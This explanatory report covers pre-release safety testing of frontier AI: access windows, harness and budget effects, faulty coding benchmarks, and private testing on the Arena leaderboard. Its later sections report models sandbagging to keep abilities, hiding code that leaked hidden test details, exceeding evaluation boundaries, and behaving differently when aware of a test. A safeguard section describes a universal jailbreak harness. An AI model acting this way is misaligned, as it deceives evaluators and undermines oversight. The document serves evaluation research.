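*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original sources. Two of the entries have separate support, as Charnock and colleagues give the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the dates shown.

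| Model | Released | Evaluator | Published window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
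| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2 to 9 April) |

None of these evaluations had 20 business days of testing. GPT-5's came closest, since METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August. miclchen notes that it is unclear whether METR's access continued until the release.

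The units make some entries hard to compare. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI counted business days, since 15 business days make three weeks. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 are calendar days and include only six weekdays. If a standard counts access time in business days, reports need to use the same unit.

Testing time can be shorter than access time. METR received the first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and delivered preliminary findings on 14 November, so it had to fit both testing and analysis into those ten days. CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it attacking the model.

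Some outside testing has lasted longer. Outside experts began probing GPT-4o for OpenAI about ten weeks before its release in May 2024, although OpenAI didn't publish how long each of them had. Many other evaluations have no published duration, so the typical length can't be inferred from the table. Still, the table shows that leading developers have released major models after outside tests far shorter than the norm, and that some of these releases came after both documents had set that norm.

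### What a short window rules out

With a week or two, evaluators can run the tests they already have and look for obvious weaknesses. They usually can't build new tests, which matters most when the old ones are uninformative about a new model.

Apollo faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it decided "to not provide any formal assessment" of the model at that stage.

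One commentary, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, attributes the outcome to the model's awareness of being tested, which was too strong for Apollo to get meaningful results. The system card gives this some support. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic reports that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its output.

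The two explanations are compatible. If a model recognises the existing tests, an evaluator has to design less recognisable ones, and that takes time. Apollo's new experiments might not have worked even with more days, but the short window meant that Apollo couldn't find out before the release. Apollo's decision was also more informative than a clean result from tests the model could recognise, since readers might have taken such a result as reassurance.

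Short windows also limit how often an evaluator can repeat a test. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a hypothetical team that plans ten runs in the weeks before a launch, loses three to technical failures, and, with everyone else ready to release, reports five. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, the chance that it never succeeds in ten runs is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That chance rises to 59% with five runs and falls to about 4% with 30.

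Evaluators also need time to read transcripts, the full records of what the model did in each run. A score can't show whether a model cheated, refused or failed because a tool broke. Reading 500 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. Software can pick out suspicious runs, but someone still has to check them. An evaluator in a hurry may check only the surprising successes, which would catch false alarms but miss failures on tasks the model can actually do.

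A later checkpoint creates more work for the evaluator. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in its eight days. If a new version arrives near the end, the evaluator must either repeat a few tests on it or rely on results from the older one, and neither shows for certain how the released model behaves.

Deeper access can partly make up for limited testing time. Log-probabilities give more precise results from fewer runs, and good information about the model saves evaluators from working out its settings. Charnock and colleagues warn that this substitution has limits because evaluators need time to use additional access. A long list of training data, for example, is of little use to a team with three days. Extra time or documents also cannot replace white-box access for finding certain flaws, such as backdoors.

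### Why developers limit access

Developers' main argument for limiting access is security, and it gets stronger as access deepens. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's internal design, which are trade secrets. Evaluators who study a filter learn how to get past it, and their notes would help an attacker if leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

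Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts and sorted the risks of outside testing into seven categories. The risks include theft of the model, tampering with it, and reconstruction of its abilities from its outputs. More mundane ones, such as stolen login details or an account left open after the evaluation, can affect black-box access too, so no form of outside testing is free of risk.

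Most of the replies accept the risk and propose ways to manage it. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, issue accounts that expire, give each evaluator only the access its work requires, and log what the evaluator does. They can show the most sensitive documents in supervised reading rooms, which other industries already have.

Evaluators can take their own measures to protect the model. METR limits who knows about an unreleased model and keeps a separate private copy of its code for each evaluation. It also checks the backgrounds of new staff, logs slips and near misses, and commissions security tests and audits at least once a year.

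Some protections can interfere with the evaluation itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a company, lists possible controls such as company-managed devices, activity logs and restrictions on taking copies away. It warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluation's independence. A log kept to detect theft can also show the developer which weaknesses the evaluator is investigating. The document also recommends setting out clear access rights in the agreement, so that a developer can't restrict access after the evaluator starts finding problems.

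Developers also point to the burden on their staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, which would leave less to negotiate each time.

These arguments justify limiting the depth of access better than they justify limiting its length. Once Anthropic had given UK AISI access to Claude Opus 4.6, another 17 working days would have added some exposure, but much less than new kinds of access would have. The stronger reason for short windows is the release schedule. Waiting four weeks is expensive in a competitive market, and developers often keep improving a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator that insisted on 20 days might thoroughly test a version that is never released.

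UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the model to be released but are available earlier. Evaluators could then build tests and read transcripts in advance, and use the last days to check whether the final model behaves the same way. UK AISI considers it an open scientific question how similar the two models must be. Testing on proxies still seems the most practical way to fit 20 days of work into a fast release schedule, provided that developers share early checkpoints.

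Access terms may become stricter for tests of hacking ability. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that it would review its approach to outside testing after its models went beyond the intended boundaries of evaluations by UK AISI and Irregular. Irregular paused the evaluations concerned. The review covers how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and the reporting of incidents.

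OpenAI wants to preserve "the value of rigorous independent evaluation", and most of these terms are reasonable for a test that lets a model attack computer systems. But the terms could still reduce what evaluators receive. AL1, the most basic level of the taxonomy, includes lowered safeguards, but an evaluator may now have to justify them case by case. If OpenAI and the evaluator wait until a checkpoint is ready to settle the terms, the negotiation will use up testing days. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on safeguards, isolation and stopping conditions.

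## Test conditions that allow a fair comparison between models

Two evaluators can have the same model, the same access and the same 20 days and still report different scores, because an AI agent's score also depends on the harness, the budget and the scoring rule. The harness runs the model's commands, returns the results, retries after errors and keeps a record of earlier steps. The budget limits how many attempts the agent gets and how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. The scoring rule converts the agent's work into a number.

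The scoring rule alone can change which model comes first. UK AISI ran GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks before its release, and OpenAI published two results in the model's system card. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, which put it second among the models UK AISI had tested. When it needed only one success in five attempts, it scored 90.5% and came first. The margins of error were about 16 and 13 percentage points respectively, so neither ranking is secure. The more relevant score also depends on the use. An attacker can often try again, so the five-attempt score better reflects the threat. The first attempt matters more to a customer who wants a job done without supervision.

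### Matching the harness to the claim

In its playbook for evaluators, OpenAI argues that evaluators should choose a harness based on which of three kinds of claim they want to support.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest capability: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The setup, the effort allowed, the cost, and why the setup is a credible stand-in for real use |
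| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup, the cost and the known limitations |
| Strength of safeguards: the safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | Whatever that attacker would build for the strongest credible attack | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

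When an evaluation is meant to show the most a system can do, a genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may show only that the setup was poor. OpenAI therefore calls avoidable weakness in the setup a "measurement failure". In a controlled comparison, a modest harness is less of a problem, provided that it holds every model back by about the same amount.

UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards shows why a safeguard test may need its own harness. After six hours of work, its experts had a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there after the safeguards blocked a request. An evaluator who only typed in prompts could have reported much stronger safeguards. OpenAI then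 updated the safeguards, but according to its system card, UK AISI could not verify the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

The six-hour figure would also be hard to compare with a figure for another company's model, because a different team might have been more skilled or known more about the filters beforehand. To rank safeguards fairly, an evaluator would have to test each model with attackers who have similar skill, similar information and the same number of hours.

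### One shared harness or one for each model

A shared harness gives every model the same tools and instructions, but it may suit some models better than others. Tuning the harness to each model shows more of what each can do, but a difference in scores may then reflect engineers' work on the harnesses, which is hard to separate from the difference between the models.

METR usually uses one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds several steps before each action: one copy of the model advises on strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated proposal. In preliminary measurements, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Requiring either harness for both models would therefore have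 favoured one company.

METR tries harnesses on a small development set of tasks, chooses one that suits the model, and then runs the main test on separate tasks. This is close to the playbook's option of a fixed set of harnesses. It treats models alike in that each has a similar chance of being tested with a suitable setup, and using separate tasks keeps METR from tuning the harness to the main test.

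*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in late 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding products, and that METR should test models both in those products and in a common harness. The essay also assumes that METR's harness is almost certainly worse than those products, but METR's February 2026 experiment gives little support for this.

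METR measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. To see how much of each difference could be due to chance, it repeated the comparisons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that its adaptation of the two products was rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have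 done better in that product.

Other evidence shows larger effects. GPT-5.5 does better in long hacking exercises with compaction, as noted earlier, and OpenAI cites the agent benchmark CORE-Bench, where a switch to Claude Code changed the scores and the cost. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks before and after METR moved its tests to new software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower in the new setup, while the other three models showed no significant change. An evaluator can't tell in advance which models a harness will hold back, so someone has to measure the effect.

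That is a good argument for reporting both a shared-harness score and a tuned one. The shared score lets readers compare models, the tuned score better estimates a model's maximum capability, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the harness. A small gap would also reassure readers who suspect that the shared harness favours its maker, the obvious worry about OpenAI's suggestion of Codex.

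The main objection to testing models with both a shared harness and a tuned one is the time it takes. METR usually needs one to two weeks for one time-horizon measurement of about 1,000 runs, which is as long as many evaluators have had with an unreleased model. Even when both scores are reported, companies can advertise the higher one, and tuned scores remain hard to compare if one developer spent a month on its harness and another spent a day. OpenAI recommends labelling such results as comparisons between systems. An evaluator short of time could run the second harness on a sample of tasks, which would at least reveal a large gap between the scores. If there is time for only one full test, the tuned harness is better for assessing danger and the shared one is better for ranking models.

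### The effect of the budget

UK AISI tests hacking agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the agent has to break into through a long chain of steps. OpenAI reports in its playbook that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so that result is a lower bound on what the models could do.

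UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a similar experiment on shorter hacking tasks. UK AISI and Irregular each gave a set of older and newer models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens in UK AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If each doubling adds five percentage points, for example, a model that solves 40% of tasks with 10 million tokens would need 20 million to solve 45% and 40 million to solve 50%.

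The newer models gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones, so the size of the token budget affects the comparison even when every model gets the same budget. An old and a new model can look almost equally capable at a low limit even though the new one does better at a high limit. Plotting success against budget avoids having to choose a single limit, and also shows whether scores had stopped rising by the largest budget tested.

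UK AISI sometimes sets a low token limit on purpose. To measure the long-term trend in hacking ability, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness. UK AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the best models solve so many of the tasks that UK AISI can't calculate a trend. The low limit is reasonable for a controlled comparison, but quoting the result as the most a model can do would misuse it.

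A single run with a large token budget is affordable. With a budget of 50 million tokens, the average run cost UK AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. But running 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 at the average price, for one model in one harness. With fewer attempts, chance has a larger effect on the results. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a corporate network, while UK AISI later reported three successes in ten on the same test. Chance could easily explain that difference with so few attempts.

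Irregular has proposed cost per success as a further measure, calculated as the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose one model succeeds in 5% of attempts at $10 each, and another in 20% of attempts at $60 each. The first costs $200 per success and the second costs $300, so a patient attacker with limited money might prefer the model with the lower success rate.

These results come from hacking tasks, where an agent can often tell whether an attack has worked and try something else. A larger token budget may help less on other tasks. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, the preliminary result on software tasks barely changed.

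### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. Developers quoted their scores side by side for well over a year, although they had run the benchmark under different conditions.

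| Developer and model | Tasks | Trials averaged | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Reasoning off |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| OpenAI, from o3-mini onwards | 477 | 4 | The same subset of tasks each time |
| Google, Gemini 3 | 500 | 10 | A command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting answers |

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and gave it a planning tool, which it removed for Claude 4. Even comparisons between Anthropic's own models therefore relied on different tests.

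Some differences in test conditions matter more than others. Averaging over 25 trials instead of five makes a score steadier but doesn't systematically raise it. Turning on reasoning or adding a tool can raise it, but nobody can work out by how much from the published scores. Leaving out tasks can change a score only within a range that anyone can calculate. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks has solved about 382. On all 500, it would score about 76% if it failed every missing task and 81% if it solved them all. That difference of nearly five points is almost as large as the best models' gain over the six months to February 2026, when the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

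Even under identical conditions, SWE-bench Verified would have been an unreliable benchmark, because many of its tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task's tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", however well it worked.

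Faults like this don't affect all models equally. A model trained on the original fix could use the right function name, while a model that is better at programming but hadn't seen the fix would fail. OpenAI found signs of such contamination in models from all three companies. It stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

The replacement had similar problems. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A model that failed every broken task could not have scored much above 70%, so the best models must have passed some of them. In certain tasks, the tests were weak enough to accept incomplete work.

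The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a uniform setup for all models, which removes the differences between harnesses that made the older scores hard to compare. A uniform setup can't remove faults in the tasks, so evaluators need to check for those separately, preferably by reading failed and successful attempts from several companies' models.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

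METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted under a confidentiality agreement, shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is expressed in human working time. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than humans do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure an agent's time horizon, the human completion time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the rest. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) to the results, where p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly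 success falls as tasks get longer.

If a model solves nearly all the short tasks, its estimated time horizon depends mostly on the few long ones. METR's set of 228 tasks contains 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. Rescoring a handful of long tasks can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

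| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This gives no credit for work the model didn't do, but it may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at the task. Finding loopholes is a different ability, though it may interest someone who worries about a model's ability to get round controls.

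Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks in any case.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own tests, which an outside evaluation is meant to check.

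Reward hacking also inflated the first estimate for GPT-5.4 until human reviewers found it. A fair comparison therefore requires the same scoring rule and equal effort to find cheating, since an evaluator who reads fewer transcripts will miss more of it. Even then, the standard rule penalises a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but evaluators often don't have time to do this before a release.

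#### How far the horizons themselves compare

Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It couldn't fully repeat the measurements for the others, partly because some models were no longer available. Anyone comparing old and new estimates could mistake the effect of the changed tasks for a difference in ability.

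Two outside analyses suggest treating single time-horizon figures with caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A rise in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in the human times affect all models that attempt the same tasks, so they distort comparisons between models less than they distort each model's horizon in hours.

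*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents measurements that METR released in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. A human judge is harder to fool with a trick in the code than an automatic test, but judges can disagree. Evaluators who use human judges to compare models need to keep the instructions constant and, where possible, hide which model produced which answer.

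### Sandbagging and awareness of the test

An evaluator can give every model the same harness and budget but cannot ensure that each one performs as well as it can. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) reported that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to keep its abilities from being removed.

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 with and without the threat that a high score could lead to the model losing an ability or not being released. The threat did not lower its score. In the main test, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly despite an incentive to stay below 50%, and it scored 100% in two simpler tests. According to OpenAI's system card, it was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag in any of these tests.

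This result is harder to interpret because the model showed signs of test awareness in 52% of the samples with the threat and in none without it. Sometimes it explicitly said it was being tested for sandbagging or deception. The model may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have realised that the evaluators were looking for sandbagging and behaved accordingly, and the score is the same in both cases. The playbook does not settle how outside evaluators should test for this kind of misaligned behaviour, and none of its three claims quite covers it.

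Apollo Research (2026) calls a model's awareness of being tested "verbalized" when it appears in the model's reasoning, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness. A fall in the measured rate could therefore mean that a model is less aware or that its awareness is less visible, as Apollo noted about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning mentioned tests less often. The trade publication Forkast concludes that the model had learned to hide its awareness, because it reasoned more often about how its work would be graded. This is poor evidence of concealment, since Apollo could read that reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI have found that some models speculate so elaborately about their situation that it is hard to say whether they believe they are being tested.

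Tools that read a model's internal activity can detect that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't write this down. Anthropic used such tools on Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

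A small experiment shows how an evaluator could measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%, which doubled the gap between the models from 23 percentage points to 46. The experiment covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

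## Private testing before release on public leaderboards

A ranking is unfair, even under identical test conditions, if one developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The dispute over this practice centres on Arena, a leaderboard that started in May 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, later took the name LMArena, and is now a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

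### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena calls each comparison a battle. Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry. It gives each model j an unknown strength R_j and assumes that voters prefer model j to model k with probability

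P(j beats k) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_j) + exp(R_k)).

Arena's software then finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that never battled each other if a chain of other battles connects them. Arena converts the strengths into scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning just over 51%.

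The formula can also correct for known biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two biases in these votes, one in favour of the answer on the left and one in favour of models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each.

The leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) noted that the first-ranked model would beat the twentieth in only 58% of battles. That is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so a small error in a score can move a model several places. Arena publishes a margin of error for each score, but Hays and colleagues found that Arena did not allow ties in the ranks.

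Developers can also enter unreleased models in Arena, which shows them to voters under anonymous labels, gives the developer the results privately and then removes the models. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models. A developer can therefore test ten candidates and release the one that scores best, and readers of the leaderboard will not learn about the other nine.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

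Singh, Nan and colleagues published the main investigation of this practice, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers (Arena's word for developers) between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this interest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified private tests by collecting about 5,800 battles from Arena's live site between January and March 2025 and tracing the anonymous models to their developers. It attributed 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release and ten to Google. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 Meta variants, for a total of 43. The paper found no variants from academic labs. According to its conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then released one model publicly, and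 it ranked second.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any provider could test as many variants as LMArena had capacity for, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

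They also pointed out that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. This only partly answers the complaint about secrecy, because in the same reply they promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants. A small lab that read the earlier policy might not have known it could ask to do so.

#### Unequal data and silent removals

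Battles also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

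LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% given in the version of the paper it had read. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The low figure, 8.9% in the later text, covers only 41 fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. Data is concentrated in a few companies on either count, although LMArena attributes part of this to showing the best models more often for its visitors' benefit.

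Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement, while Arena's official list of retired models named 47. About 88% of open models had almost disappeared from battles, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

Removals can distort the ranking even when they affect everyone equally, because a retired model keeps a score from older prompts. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian or Chinese would be underrated if it left early. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models with a changing mix of tasks, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

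### The luck in the best of several scores

Part of the advantage of private testing comes from pure chance, and the size of that part can be calculated. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, each with a true score of R. Each variant receives a limited number of votes, so its measured score is R + sZ, where s is the standard error and Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The best measured score is R plus s times the largest of the N draws.

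A single draw falls below a value z with probability Φ(z), so all N draws fall below it with probability Φ(z)^N. The average value of the largest draw is therefore

m(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of z. On average, the best score exceeds the truth by s × m(N).

| Variants tested | m(N) | Average excess if s = 10 points | Average excess if s = 6 points |
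|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 13 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. With s = 10, going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, while going from ten to 50 adds only seven. At three points per place, an excess of 15 points moves a model up about five places.

The standard error, s, is roughly 350 divided by the square root of the number of votes if the model's opponents are about as strong as it is and have well-established scores. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and six after 3,000.

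Other estimates are similar. LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found an excess of about 11 points. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated a gain of about ten points from 27 variants with 3,464 votes, the median number at launch.

Singh and colleagues gave much larger figures of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Luck alone cannot explain the first figure, because that would require a standard error of 65 points, which corresponds to fewer than 30 votes per variant. The figures are larger because, as Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* explains, the simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality between variants. The result therefore depended on how large the researchers assumed those differences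 to be. Arena is right that 100 points greatly overstates the effect of luck, but its own estimate of 11 points is still enough to move a model up three or four places on the leaderboard.

#### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so s was about ten.

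LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since two identical models whose scores each have a standard error of 10 points will differ by about 11 points on average. But the criticism still stands, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

The researchers then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The variants scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance would rarely produce a 38-point gap with scores this precise, so voters probably preferred one variant to the other.

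The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. This is roughly true on Arena, where each variant receives its own prompts and votes, but not on a fixed benchmark, where similar variants tend to fail the same questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies the fixed-benchmark case. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of r, the average excess shrinks to s × √(1 − r) × m(N). With r = 0.5 and s = 10, the average excess from testing 27 variants is 14 points instead of 20.

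### What fresh votes remove

Arena's main defence is that a model's luck in private testing does not last. Once the model is public, new visitors vote on it, and their votes do not depend on that luck, so its score should move back toward its true value.

This works fully only if Arena leaves the private votes out of the public score, a condition Hays and colleagues also attach to private testing. Suppose a model gained 20 points by luck from 1,000 private votes. If Arena adds 1,000 new votes to the old ones, about ten of those points remain, and with 4,000 new votes, four remain. If Arena discards the private votes, the expected error disappears at once.

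Arena can discard older votes when it chooses to. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. But its policy does not require it to do this for every model that was tested privately.

#### Picking a better variant

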